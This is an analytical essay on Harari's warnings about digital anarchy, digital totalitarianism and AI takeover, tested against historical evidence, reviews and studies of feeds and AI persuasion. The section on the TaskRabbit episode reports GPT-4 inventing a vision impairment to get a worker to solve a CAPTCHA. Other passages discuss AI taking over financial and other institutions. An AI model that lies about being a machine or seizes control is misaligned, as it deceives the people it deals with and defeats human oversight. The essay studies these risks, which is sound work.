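# Yuval Noah Harari on digital anarchy and digital totalitarianism

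## What Harari said, and when

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and philosopher whose books, including *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, have sold more than 50 million copies. He has a doctorate from Oxford, has taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, he argues that artificial intelligence endangers democracy in two opposite ways. Algorithms and bots (programs that post or converse online, sometimes passing as people) could crowd the public conversation until debate and trust in institutions break down, which Harari calls digital anarchy. Computers could also let a central authority watch and direct everyone all the time, which is digital totalitarianism.

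Harari had warned about surveillance since 2018, at first calling the danger "digital dictatorship". His worry about public debate became more prominent later, and in 2026 he spoke mostly about his fear that AI itself will take control.

### The theory behind the terms

Harari begins *Nexus* by asking why humans have gained enormous power without becoming wise with it. He thinks old fables are wrong to blame the vanity of individuals. In these stories, Phaethon borrows the sun god's chariot and cannot steer it, and Goethe's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In his view, nobody acquires great power alone. It comes from cooperation among very large numbers of people, held together by information.

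An information network consists of people, documents and machines, and the information that links them. A shared story can connect far more people than personal acquaintance can, because nobody keeps up close bonds with more than a few hundred others. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, almost all of them strangers to one another, and Harari describes the Bible as a kind of central connector that any number of people can plug into.

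A story need not be true to do this. Harari attacks what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that enough information leads to truth, that truth leads to power and wisdom, and that deluded networks therefore lose in the long run. He replies that Nazism and Stalinism were two of the strongest networks anyone has ever created, and that both relied on delusions. He thinks the advantage liberal democracies had gained by the 1990s is probably temporary, and that a new totalitarian regime might succeed where Hitler and Stalin failed. Such a regime might be so powerful that later generations would not even try to expose its lies.

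Self-correcting mechanisms protect a network from its own delusions. These are institutions, such as a free press, courts and elections, that find and repair the network's errors. Robinson's 2026 review in Philosophy Now, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, follows Harari in saying that science and democracy mostly have such mechanisms, while religion and totalitarianism mostly lack them. Barcelona City Council's review, *Nexus*, describes a democracy's legislature, executive, courts, press and universities as separate nodes that keep one another in check. In its account, a totalitarian regime sends all information to a single hub and keeps control through the state, the party and the secret police. The hub receives more information than it can process and makes serious mistakes, which nobody is there to correct.

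Duncan, in *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, a review for The New York Times, boils the thesis down to this: democracies and dictatorships differ in how they handle information. If that is right, information technology matters to politics in a very direct way. Whatever makes it cheaper to gather information in one place, or harder for scattered people to exchange it, shifts the balance between the two kinds of regime. (Whether the history bears this out is a separate matter, and reviewers have disputed it.)

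The remaining idea is the democratic conversation, the public exchange among citizens that Harari thinks democracy consists of. People cannot debate or decide about events they do not know about. As Robinson relays the argument, large-scale democracy is a modern development because few people in earlier times had the education to take part. Because democracy depends on informed citizens, Harari looks for its weak point in the media at least as much as in the army or the constitution.

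### The wording in *Nexus*

The phrase "digital anarchy" appears in chapter 9, "Democracies: Can We Still Hold a Conversation?", on page 340 of the US edition. According to Robinson, Harari argues there that digital totalitarianism is only one of the threats to democracy, and that "its seeming opposite, digital anarchy" is another. The words "seeming opposite" and the gloss that follows them, about chaos in both public debate and social order, are Robinson's, but Robinson attributes the contrast to Harari.

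In the book, digital anarchy and digital totalitarianism both threaten democracies. Readers have added the idea that each society must end up with one or the other. The reviewer for Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, gives two reasons why Harari thinks democracies are vulnerable. The first, which corresponds to digital anarchy, is that misinformation and bots hamper the "free public conversation on key issues" that democracy requires. The second is that computers make more and more of the decisions. Voters rarely understand how, so they cannot challenge the leaders who rely on those computers, and a democracy loses transparency, accountability and its ability to correct itself. A country could suffer from both at once. Its citizens might argue online without listening to one another while an algorithm that none of them understands decides who gets a loan.

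The two conditions can also come one after the other. *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in Tasmanian Times, recounts his view that people confused by widespread bad information turn to strong leaders and simple stories. Digital anarchy could then lead to dictatorship, because people who can no longer settle anything by talking may accept someone who decides for them. Calling the two conditions opposites is therefore misleading about how they relate over time.

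In Chapter 10, "Totalitarianism: All Power to the Algorithms?", Harari adds that AI threatens dictators too. Deccan Herald calls its effect on totalitarian regimes a mixed bag, and Robinson relays the reason, which is that nobody can send an AI to the gulag. So Harari's message to democracies is not, or not only, that autocrats would gain if democracies lost.

In the British paperback, chapter 9 takes up 43 pages and chapter 10 only 13. Chapter 9 covers more than anarchy, so the page count is a rough guide to emphasis, but it fits a book mainly concerned with how democracies fail.

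*The Perspectives of Democratic Decision-Making in the Information Society* (2016) paired the two dangers before Harari did, setting an Orwellian surveillance society next to a "radically liberal anarchy" in which only the law of the strongest applies. In that paper, anarchy grows out of anonymous networks that even intelligence services cannot penetrate, so the state loses sight of its citizens. In Harari's version, anarchy comes from citizens losing the ability to reason with each other, which can happen even if the state sees them perfectly well.

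### Surveillance first, conversation later

In January 2018 Harari gave a talk titled *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018) at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He told a panel the same week that if democracy could not adapt to the new conditions, people would come to live under digital dictatorship, and that the owners of data would decide the future.

The reasoning behind the slogan appeared that autumn in The Atlantic. Harari (2018) opened *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* by calling democracies blips in history, since monarchies, oligarchies and other authoritarian governments have been far more common. He then gave a technical reason why the blip might end. The twentieth-century contest between democracy and dictatorship, he told National Geographic (2018), was a struggle between different systems as well as between ethical ideas. Democracies spread information and decisions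 among many people, while dictatorships gathered them at the centre, where nobody could process them fast enough. AI may reverse that advantage. In a passage excerpted by Democracy Digest, Harari argued that machine learning works better with more information to analyse, so a system that pools all its data could become far more efficient than one that scatters it.

This argument depends on a claim about returns to scale. If extra data stop helping beyond some point, or if frightened people give the centre false data, the centralised system gains less than Harari supposes. The essay was already about efficiency as much as cruelty, and his remedy follows from the same premise about scale. He asked readers to keep too much data from being concentrated in too few hands, and to find ways of keeping distributed processing more efficient than centralised processing.

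Harari also made an argument about employment. He opened the third section, "The Rise of Digital Dictatorships," by saying that as many people lose their economic value, they might also lose their political power. The National Geographic interviewer quoted a related prediction of his, that Big Data algorithms might concentrate all power in a tiny elite. In 2018, Harari still pictured the dictator as a person, or a small group of people, using very capable machines.

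Digital anarchy appeared in Harari's warnings that year only as a tactic. In a TED talk, he named more efficient dictatorships as the greatest danger now facing liberal democracy. He also said that democracy's enemies hack people's feelings of fear, hate and vanity, and use them "to polarize and destroy". He was already worried about the public conversation, but the polarisation he described was deliberate and hostile. By 2024 he was also blaming platform algorithms that spread outrage merely because it holds people's attention.

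Two years later he compressed the surveillance argument into a formula. Back at Davos in January 2020, Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, named three existential challenges, nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption, and spent his time on the last because he thought his audience knew the other two. Under disruption he listed a global "useless class", data colonialism and digital dictatorships. The Sociable, a technology news site, quoted his description of dictatorships "that will monitor everyone all the time" and the equation that went with it:

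B × C × D = AHH

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data, and AHH for the ability to hack humans. Harari uses "hack" to mean understanding a person better than they understand themselves, and so being able to predict and steer their choices. The formula multiplies B, C and D, so if any one of them is zero, the product is zero. A secret police force with a file on every citizen could not make use of the files without the computing power to read them, and computers could not identify what matters in the files without biological knowledge. Otherwise, the formula is a mnemonic. Its terms have no units, Harari offered no way to measure them, and the formula does not specify how much of each a government would need.

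The formula also leaves out public debate. It describes one party that knows about another, but not citizens talking to each other. Harari began to address this in 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and programs could now hold a conversation in fluent prose. When Harari spoke that year with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, he talked about the collapse of conversation.

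By September 2024 Harari had warned of both digital totalitarianism and digital anarchy. That month he published *Nexus* and an essay in The New York Times that brought his argument about democratic conversation to newspaper readers. His proposal to ban counterfeit humans, meaning bots that pretend to be people, belongs to this later argument. It would have made little sense as a response to the dangers he described in 2018, when his concern was a government or company that knew too much.

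The paperback came out in 2025, and the publisher advertised new and updated material in it. Harari added an afterword of about twelve pages after the epilogue. Democracies and totalitarianism still have a chapter each in the part of the book titled "Computer Politics".

### The statements of 2026

On 5 October 2026 Harari spoke with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel peace prize in 2021, before about 900 people at the Union Chapel in London. The Nerve, the British outlet that hosted the conversation, published an extract, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), with a headline quoting Harari: "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human."

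He considers the loss of human control to AI worse. He bases his case on a distinction between tools, which do nothing until somebody decides how to use them, and agents, which make decisions. He had given examples that July in Lisbon, in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an El País interview with Jiménez Barca (2026). A knife cannot choose whether to cut salad or commit murder, and nuclear energy does not decide whether to destroy a city or light it. But an AI drone could decide which building to hit, and an AI weapon could invent another weapon that nobody had thought of.

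In London he also argued from precedent, saying that there is no known case, in history or in evolution, of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens, he said, do not control humans. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because people design AI, train it and decide when to switch it on, and chickens did none of this with humans. Harari told The Nerve's audience that people are still in control and could stay in control by making the right decisions, but that wrong ones could hand the future to something else "within a very short time". He wants people to use existing systems in medicine and transport, and to stop the race to superintelligence, which he called ideological and almost religious.

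Harari expects AIs to take over through institutions rather than through war. According to Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija i kraj ljudske dominacije* (2026), a Bosnian report on a Financial Times podcast, he told listeners not to wait for killer robots running through the streets. In an interview with The Economist, which the Chilean site El Mostrador covered in *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he predicted that AIs would take control of the financial system and said that we might have passed some critical thresholds by 2028. At Davos in January he had compared AIs to immigrants. Digital Watch's summary of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, reports that he warned of millions of AI newcomers who would take jobs, change cultures and perhaps be loyal to foreign companies or governments, and that he asked leaders whether they meant to recognise AIs as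 legal persons.

Harari had voiced this fear before 2026. Fortune (2023) reported his warnings about AI as an alien threat in September 2023, alongside objections from people such as Nick Clegg of Meta, who called the language models of the time "quite stupid", a criticism that is now dated. The prologue of *Nexus* mentions technologies that might escape human control and "enslave or annihilate us". *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels's interview about the book for Noema magazine, contains the point about tools and agents in nearly its present form. In California in October 2024, a few weeks after the book was published, Harari asked whether history would continue as the story of people or of "alien AI agents", as quoted in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*. His emphasis changed in 2026, and he now ranks this fear above fascism.

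His interviews that summer did not all emphasize the same danger, though. The journalist Nicola Abé also met him in Lisbon, and according to the introduction to Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he explains why humanity should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. In September a Spanish newspaper ran an interview by the same journalist, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* (Abe, 2026), whose headline says that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big technology companies. These complaints are about human beings and their companies. They fit with the London remarks if the companies matter mainly because they are running the race that could end in a loss of control, but someone who heard only one of these interviews could reach a different conclusion about who or what is to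 blame.

Digital totalitarianism needs a central power. In 2018 Harari thought this might be a tiny elite, but in 2026 he thinks it might be the AI itself. If so, a human dictator would be the second-worst outcome. A dictator grows old, has rivals, and can at least want some of the same things as the people under him, which is presumably part of what "still human" means. Much of the surveillance argument still applies, because an AI could make equally good use of the data that would let a government hack its citizens.

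The role of digital anarchy in Harari's argument changes more. It was one of two ways for a democracy to fail, and now looks more like a reason people might fail to stop the larger danger. The Nerve quotes him complaining that humanity has the most sophisticated information technology in its history, "But we can no longer agree". El Mostrador reports that he expects people to stop trusting one another. He says keeping control depends on making the right decisions soon, which would be hard for a public that cannot hold a conversation.

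The new emphasis is also harder to test, because it concerns a takeover that, by Harari's own account, has not happened. Researchers can already measure whether bots change opinions or whether cameras help an autocrat put down protests.

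## The historical evidence and the reviewers' objections

Harari bases his concern about AI on how earlier information technologies affected politics. He sees democracy as a conversation among citizens, which elections alone do not provide, since North Korea also holds them. In the ancient world people had to gather in one place to talk, so democracy existed only in city states such as Athens and in smaller tribes. Harari told one interviewer that larger conversations became possible only with modern information technology, beginning with newspapers in countries like the Netherlands and England in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The telegraph, radio and television later extended them to millions of people. He thinks totalitarian regimes needed the same kind of inventions. He infers that it is "an open question" whether democracy can survive a change in the technology underneath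 it, a remark that appears in Conversational Leadership's *democracy is a conversation*.

Historical evidence could overturn two of these steps: that no large premodern democracy existed, and that no premodern technology would have let millions of people confer. The claim that large democracies were impossible before the newspaper is an inference from those two steps, and a similar inference leads to the claim that totalitarian rule was impossible before something like radio.

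Harari's warning about AI does not follow from the claim that large democracies need mass media. That claim implies that a country would lose its democracy if it lost its newspapers and broadcasters, but AI does not take newspapers away. The warning also requires the premise that bots and algorithms spoil the conversation that older media made possible, which the history of newspapers cannot establish.

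The journalist Gwynne Dyer made a similar argument about communication. In a passage reproduced in *democracy 2.0* (2018), he argued that tyranny solved a communications problem for large societies until print arrived. He thought modern people had not invented the principle of equality but "just reclaimed it", which raises the question of how democratic earlier societies were.

### Democracy before newspapers

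The political scientist David Stasavage thinks early democracy was common. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), he uses the term for systems in which a ruler had to govern together with a council or assembly, and distinguishes them from modern democracy, with its competitive elections. He said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast that about half of the 186 societies in a standard anthropological sample had early democracy, though he warned that it is difficult to decide which ones qualify. His favourite example is the Huron of present-day Ontario, whom French Jesuits described in some 72 volumes of reports. The Huron had village, tribal and confederation councils, and any village or tribe that disliked a decision could refuse to take part in it.

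Stasavage largely agrees with Harari about size. Mesopotamian cities often governed themselves through councils that met face to face. When someone conquered several cities and formed a kingdom, the larger state tended towards autocracy.

Harari explains the pattern by whether citizens can talk to one another, while Stasavage explains it by what the ruler knows and whom the ruler can employ. In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue that rulers were more likely to share power with councils where they could not tell how much revenue people were able to pay. They tested this by checking whether councils were more common where the land's suitability for farming varied more locally, since uneven land makes a harvest hard for an outsider to guess. Their results also suggest that a bureaucracy able to measure output could take the council's place.

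If this is right, large ancient states were autocratic mainly because they had officials, and better communication among their subjects might not have changed that. Both China and medieval Europe had commercial revolutions in which towns grew rich. The emperors of the Song dynasty already had a bureaucracy that could tax the new wealth, while European kings had to bargain with the towns for it. (Song China also had printed books, so print was certainly not enough to produce a democracy.)

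The bargaining in Europe produced assemblies for whole kingdoms centuries before the first newspaper. These assemblies did face the difficulty Harari describes. Many towns gave their representatives binding instructions, and the representatives had to go home and ask about any proposal their instructions didn't cover. The English Crown removed this delay in the mid-fourteenth century by insisting that members of parliament come with full powers to decide, a change in the rules that needed no new technology. The Dutch Republic, the richest society of the seventeenth century and an early home of newspapers, kept binding instructions until the end of the eighteenth, and a city could still refuse to pay for warships.

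Whether these assemblies count against Harari depends on how we define democracy. English peasants had little say in parliament, as Stasavage concedes, and in some towns only the richest merchants sat on the council. Harari could fairly answer that this was not a conversation among millions. But he counts Athens as a democracy, although it excluded women and slaves. A strict definition that requires a vote for every adult would rule out nearly all the small premodern democracies along with the large ones, so comparing small and large ones would no longer teach us anything about technology. Stasavage has trouble with definitions too. John Keane, a historian of democracy, complains in *Book review* that Stasavage leaves "ruler", "council" and "governance" undefined, and calls them "strange fits in the vocabulary of democracy".

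A narrower claim survives, since none of the examples Stasavage gave Carroll is a premodern state in which most men across a large territory regularly took part in governing. But this does not show that newspapers made the difference. Stasavage says that land was plentiful and settlers were scarce in Britain's American colonies, so the people running the colonies offered the vote to attract settlers, who could also leave and found another town if they disliked their rulers. Newspapers may have helped the resulting democracy grow, but they do not explain why settlers were offered the vote.

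Stasavage's theory better supports Harari's other fear, digital totalitarianism. A ruler who can see what people produce has less need for their consent, and Stasavage told Carroll that any ancient autocrat would have loved a modern state's surveillance powers. He also stresses that where assemblies came before the bureaucracy, representatives kept some control over officials. Today's established democracies have that advantage, at least to begin with.

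### Print and the witch trials

Harari's main example of a new medium doing harm is the printing press, which in his view spread witch-hunting before it spread science. The dates support him. Printed books appeared in Europe around 1450. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), a handbook that described witchcraft as a satanic conspiracy and taught magistrates how to investigate and convict. Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth was not published until 1543. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions of the *Malleus*, when most books had only one. But belief in witches was far older, and theologians had worked out the conspiracy theory before the printing press existed.

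Researchers have tested whether the handbook influenced the start of witch trials, using records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire. Only about a quarter of these cities ever held a trial. The researchers compared the timing of each city's first trial with recent printings of the *Malleus*, trials in nearby cities and trade links. The odds that a city would start trials were about 30% higher when printers had produced nearly three editions in the previous ten years instead of about one. Trials nearby also raised the odds, and trade ties to other well-connected cities had a much larger association with first trials than the book did.

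The 30% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. The researchers are therefore comparing periods, and anything else that changed between those periods could explain the result. Distance from the press is a better test, because a book should reach nearby places first. Being near a city that had printed the *Malleus* made no measurable difference, though books travel and nobody knows how many copies each printer sold. Printers may also have been meeting a demand that already existed. The researchers doubt this, since only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489.

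Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, explain the hunts with hardly any reference to print. They argue that Catholic and Protestant churches, competing for followers, prosecuted witches to advertise their power to protect people from the Devil. They gathered dates and places for 43,240 people prosecuted in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, and measured competition by 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country and decade was associated with about 8% more people tried. The figure drops to about 3% after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for Europe-wide changes from decade to decade. Battles in later decades did not predict earlier trials, which is consistent with competition causing the trials. Bad weather, the best-known rival explanation, had no significant effect, and the researchers who studied the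 553 cities found none either.

Battles are a crude measure of how much churches competed for followers. Switzerland had the highest rate of prosecution in Leeson and Russ's data, with nearly 9,800 people tried in a population of about a million, but only four battles. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people.

Their theory fits the timing of the trials better than print does. They count almost no trials around 1500, thirteen years after the *Malleus* appeared. Numbers surged only around 1555, and 60% of all prosecutions in the great age of the trials fell between 1560 and 1630. The researchers behind the city data reply that a costly and dangerous practice spreads slowly, because officials first had to absorb the theory and then waited to see a neighbour act on it. That probably explains some of the delay. But the *Malleus* was printed in two batches of editions, one up to 1520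 and another from 1574 to 1620, so the surge began during a half-century lull in printing. The second batch seems to have been at least partly a response to a hunt already under way.

In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg made Lutheranism legal in the Empire, so Catholic rulers there could no longer treat Lutherans as heretics and had to compete with them. In 1648, the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory, and the witch trials fell away soon afterwards. This decline fits poorly with Harari's theory of self-correcting mechanisms. If Leeson and Russ are right, the trials declined largely because churches had less to gain from them, whether or not anyone had exposed the error.

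Local conditions also mattered. Khalil and Panza (2024), in *Religion and persecution*, found that cities with an established cult of a saint were 11 percentage points more likely to persecute Jews and hold witch trials. According to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Persecution of witches*, the big Bavarian hunts followed social and economic tensions around 1600, and some persecutors were after money. Government made a large difference. Among the 553 cities, members of the Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns, had 82% lower odds of starting trials than non-members, while the odds in free and imperial cities were nearly six times as high as elsewhere.

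So print probably helped spread a theory from inquisitors to magistrates, whose response depended on religious rivalry, local government and their neighbours. Neither group of researchers measured the spread of science, so only the dates support Harari's "before". Even this weaker version damages the naive view of information, because printers kept reissuing a false book that encouraged murder for more than 130 years.

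### The reviews

Friendly reviewers mostly praised the scope of *Nexus* and its storytelling. The paperback quotes The New York Times calling it "a useful, well-informed primer" and The Economist calling its framing "strikingly original", though publishers choose favorable quotes. The extract from The Economist's review in beSpacific's *The information wars are about to get worse, Yuval Noah Harari argues* shows more of what the reviewer valued. Besides the naive view of information, Harari rejects a "populist view" that there is no objective truth and information is only a weapon. The Guardian's reviewer found a "penetrating critique" with "some curious blind spots", among them how little Harari writes about capitalism. In the journal AI & Society, Manik Konch praised the book's "sweeping analysis".

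Other reviewers were harsher or divided. Daniel S. Smith, blogging for The Times of Israel, found the arguments "quite vacuous" but the case for studying history compelling. In *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, an essay for The Atlantic, Immerwahr (2024) compared Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which "boils all of history down to bullet points". He also granted, in lines quoted by The Week, that Harari "writes well at the scale of the species". In *The Doom Nexus*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2025) attributed the success of Harari's earlier books to "doom-mongering" and accused him of "shallow scholarship" in this one.

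*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review in Reason, identifies few of the factual errors that a charge like Ferguson's suggests. The reviewer calls Harari's account of science misleading because, if science is defined by institutions that reward scepticism and innovation, a faculty of moral philosophers also qualifies, and philosophers, in the reviewer's view, make no objective progress. But Harari also says in the same book that science corrects itself by replicating experiments, which moral philosophers cannot do. The closest he comes to a factual error is his sweeping denial that large premodern democracies existed, which he can defend only with a demanding definition of conversation.

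The complaint that he simplifies cases to fit his argument is better founded. Reason's reviewer objects that Harari's account of the fall of the Roman Republic concentrates on poor information networks and leaves out failed land reform and political brinkmanship. The reviewer adds that good communications helped bring down the republic. During his nine years fighting in Gaul, Julius Caesar sent home his *Commentaries*, probably for recital to large audiences, which kept him famous in Rome and helped him become dictator. Harari would reply that he claims only that the republic's communications could not have supported a mass democracy across the whole empire, and the reviewer half concedes this ("Maybe so"). Caesar's dispatches were also closer to broadcasting than to conversation, and Harari already holds that broadcasting can serve autocrats.

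*Out of the loop* (2024), a mostly favourable review in Australian Book Review, says that Harari sometimes cherry-picks. In writing about ancient Mesopotamia, for example, he traces how record-keeping led to bureaucracy but leaves out mathematics. The reviewer excuses this by saying that a popular historian must choose a viewpoint, and Harari himself writes at one point, "I've just told a story." That is a reasonable defence of the book as literature, but a poor one of its cases as evidence, because picking examples to illustrate a theory does not test it.

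### Determinism

Some critics think Harari blames technology for what people and economic systems do. The Guardian's remark about capitalism suggests this view, as does Australian Book Review's observation that he does not connect the problems of AI with neoliberalism. The reviewer for Reason is blunter, saying that Harari extends a bad trend as though nobody would ever develop countermeasures.

Harari repeatedly answers that technology is "seldom deterministic", which SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* takes to mean that people are not at the mercy of their inventions. His argument supports this, because if radio made both mass democracy and totalitarianism possible, it did not determine which of them a country got. Stasavage reasons in much the same way, and his rule of thumb for telling technologies apart is to ask who gains access. Cuneiform was so hard to learn that only a state elite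 could use it, whereas an alphabet made writing available to far more people.

"Seldom" is weaker than "never", and Harari does think AI tends to favour central control more than earlier machines did. Critics can dispute this tendency without calling him a determinist. Their complaint about his remedies is stronger. If people are free to choose, readers will want to know what to choose. *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (The Atlantic, 2024), the print version of Immerwahr's essay, faults him in its abstract for neither proposing specific solutions nor actively opposing the development of AI. This is a little unfair, since he does propose banning bots that pass as human, but even the reviewer for Reason, who dislikes regulation, found his proposals "strangely muted".

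In a 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, presented a similar pair of dangers as the results of a choice. He expects chaos if society lets AI spread to everyone without restraint and dystopia if a few companies or governments lock it down, and he wants a narrow path between the two. His dystopia resembles Harari's digital totalitarianism, but his chaos is broader than digital anarchy because it includes both a flood of fakes and what individuals could do with powerful AI, such as hacking or making biological weapons. Harris is mainly asking who should hold the technology, whereas the algorithms in Harari's account could cause anarchy by ruining public debate even if only a few well-behaved companies held it.

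### Arguing from history about something new

A further difficulty with Harari's use of the past is partly of his own making. He told Gardels that AI is an agent and that earlier inventions were tools, and his sixth chapter, according to its title, explains how computers differ from printing presses. The more AI resembles print, the more we can learn about it from the witch trials, but the less reason we have to think the danger unprecedented. If AI is as alien as he says, the comparison loses most of its force. Readers disagree about where he stands. According to SuperSummary's guide, he treats AI as a variation on earlier changes, while the reviewer for Australian Book Review thinks he stresses a radical break.

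A historical case can still refute a general rule, whether AI is a tool or an agent. Anyone who believes that more information always leads to truth has to explain the *Malleus*. History can also show how people behave when a new medium arrives. Magistrates copied their neighbours and churches competed to show the most zeal, and people will presumably keep doing such things when the messages come from machines.

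But historical cases cannot show how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it might come. With the printing press, people still made the decisions. Kramer wrote the *Malleus*, printers judged that it would sell, and magistrates decided to act on it, and any of them could have refused. An AI that writes the text, selects the readers and advises the magistrate would remove several of those chances at once, and no earlier case shows what would happen then. The witch trials also took decades to gather pace, which gave people time to object. Harari expects AI to leave much less time.

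## Experiments and field studies on AI in public debate

In Harari's account, digital anarchy begins when social media feeds reward outrage and bots win people's trust by feigning intimacy. Once people can no longer tell who is human, they stop trusting what they read and the institutions that rely on public debate. Eventually they accept a strongman who promises to restore order.

The blogger Tony (2024), in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, reproduced a New York Times essay in which Harari argues that an intimate friend can change our opinions in a way that mass media cannot, and that chatbots can now mass-produce such friendships. He thinks people lose by arguing about politics with a disguised bot, because the bot cannot be persuaded and learns more about the person it is trying to persuade the longer the argument lasts.

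Researchers have tested the start of this chain much more thoroughly than the end. They have good evidence about the effects of social media feeds and whether one conversation with a chatbot can change a political opinion, but less about how fakes affect trust. None of the experiments described here followed a friendship between a voter and a bot over months, or measured whether distrust makes people want a strongman.

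### What feeds do to their users

Harari discussed social media feeds with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, in a 2020 conversation published by Barmé (2020). He said that when users spend 30 minutes a day on a company's app, the company asks clever people to raise that to an hour, and they discover that fear, hate and greed hold attention best.

In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose.

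It is harder to show that angry feeds change people. In experiments published in 2023, academics worked with Meta to alter Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. One team gave users chronological feeds for three months. Another reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. Neither found a measurable change in polarisation. Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during that period, so its usual algorithm may have been worse than the one they studied.

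During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. This supports Harari on the direction of the effect, but a two-point change is far from a breakdown of public debate.

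A study of X that Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in Nature in 2026 may help explain why Meta's experiments found so little effect. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some issues, but switching it off did not reverse the change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off could therefore miss the influence the algorithm has already had. But neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party, the effect that matters most to Harari's argument.

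### The TaskRabbit worker

Harari uses a story about OpenAI's GPT-4 to show that bots can manipulate people. The model could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual labor. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the "duped" worker solved the puzzle.

The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, describes much more human help in *The TaskRabbit example*. In their opening prompt, the researchers told the model to hire someone to create an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHA puzzles. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and was "fairly forgiving" when its commands were ambiguous.

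The worker created the account without asking awkward questions. When the model tried to log in, it encountered a CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model followed the hint, and the worker solved the puzzle. When a second puzzle appeared, the worker asked, with a laughing reaction, whether "Mary" was a robot.

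GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, since the transcript marks the text that humans wrote and marks neither the excuse nor the reasoning behind it. But Harari says that the experimenters asked GPT-4 to reason out loud at this point, and it had actually been writing out its reasoning from the start. The worker sent a second answer, but the CAPTCHA timed out before the model could use it. It is also unclear from the transcript whether the worker believed the excuse or just wanted to finish a paid job.

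Vice reported that the evaluators had used a version of GPT-4 different from the final one. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's analysis, emphasises the "massive human support" the model received and accuses journalists of treating AI as a bogeyman. The post overstates this support by saying that staff directed the model to log in to the new account. The model decided to do that itself, to check that the account worked.

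In this episode, a model invented a plausible lie when the truth might have made it fail the task, and the published transcript contains no instruction to deny being a machine. Models have become far more capable since, so the help GPT-4 needed is a poor guide to what a bot would need now. But the episode provides no evidence about the power of intimacy, because it was a short business transaction between strangers.

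### Can a chatbot change a voter's mind?

Two large studies of AI persuasion came out in December 2025. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

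A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. These results support Harari's view that a machine able to converse has more influence than one that only broadcasts.

But his explanation, that a bot gains power by getting to know us, finds much less support. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, to an effect of 8.5 points without it. Earlier work had pointed the same way. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4, and Argyle, Busby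 and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive ones. (The much larger study in Science contradicts them about interaction.)

Models the researchers told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction. But the advantage of facts may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven newer models and finds that prompts to use facts help some more than others. Claude was the most persuasive overall and Grok the least.

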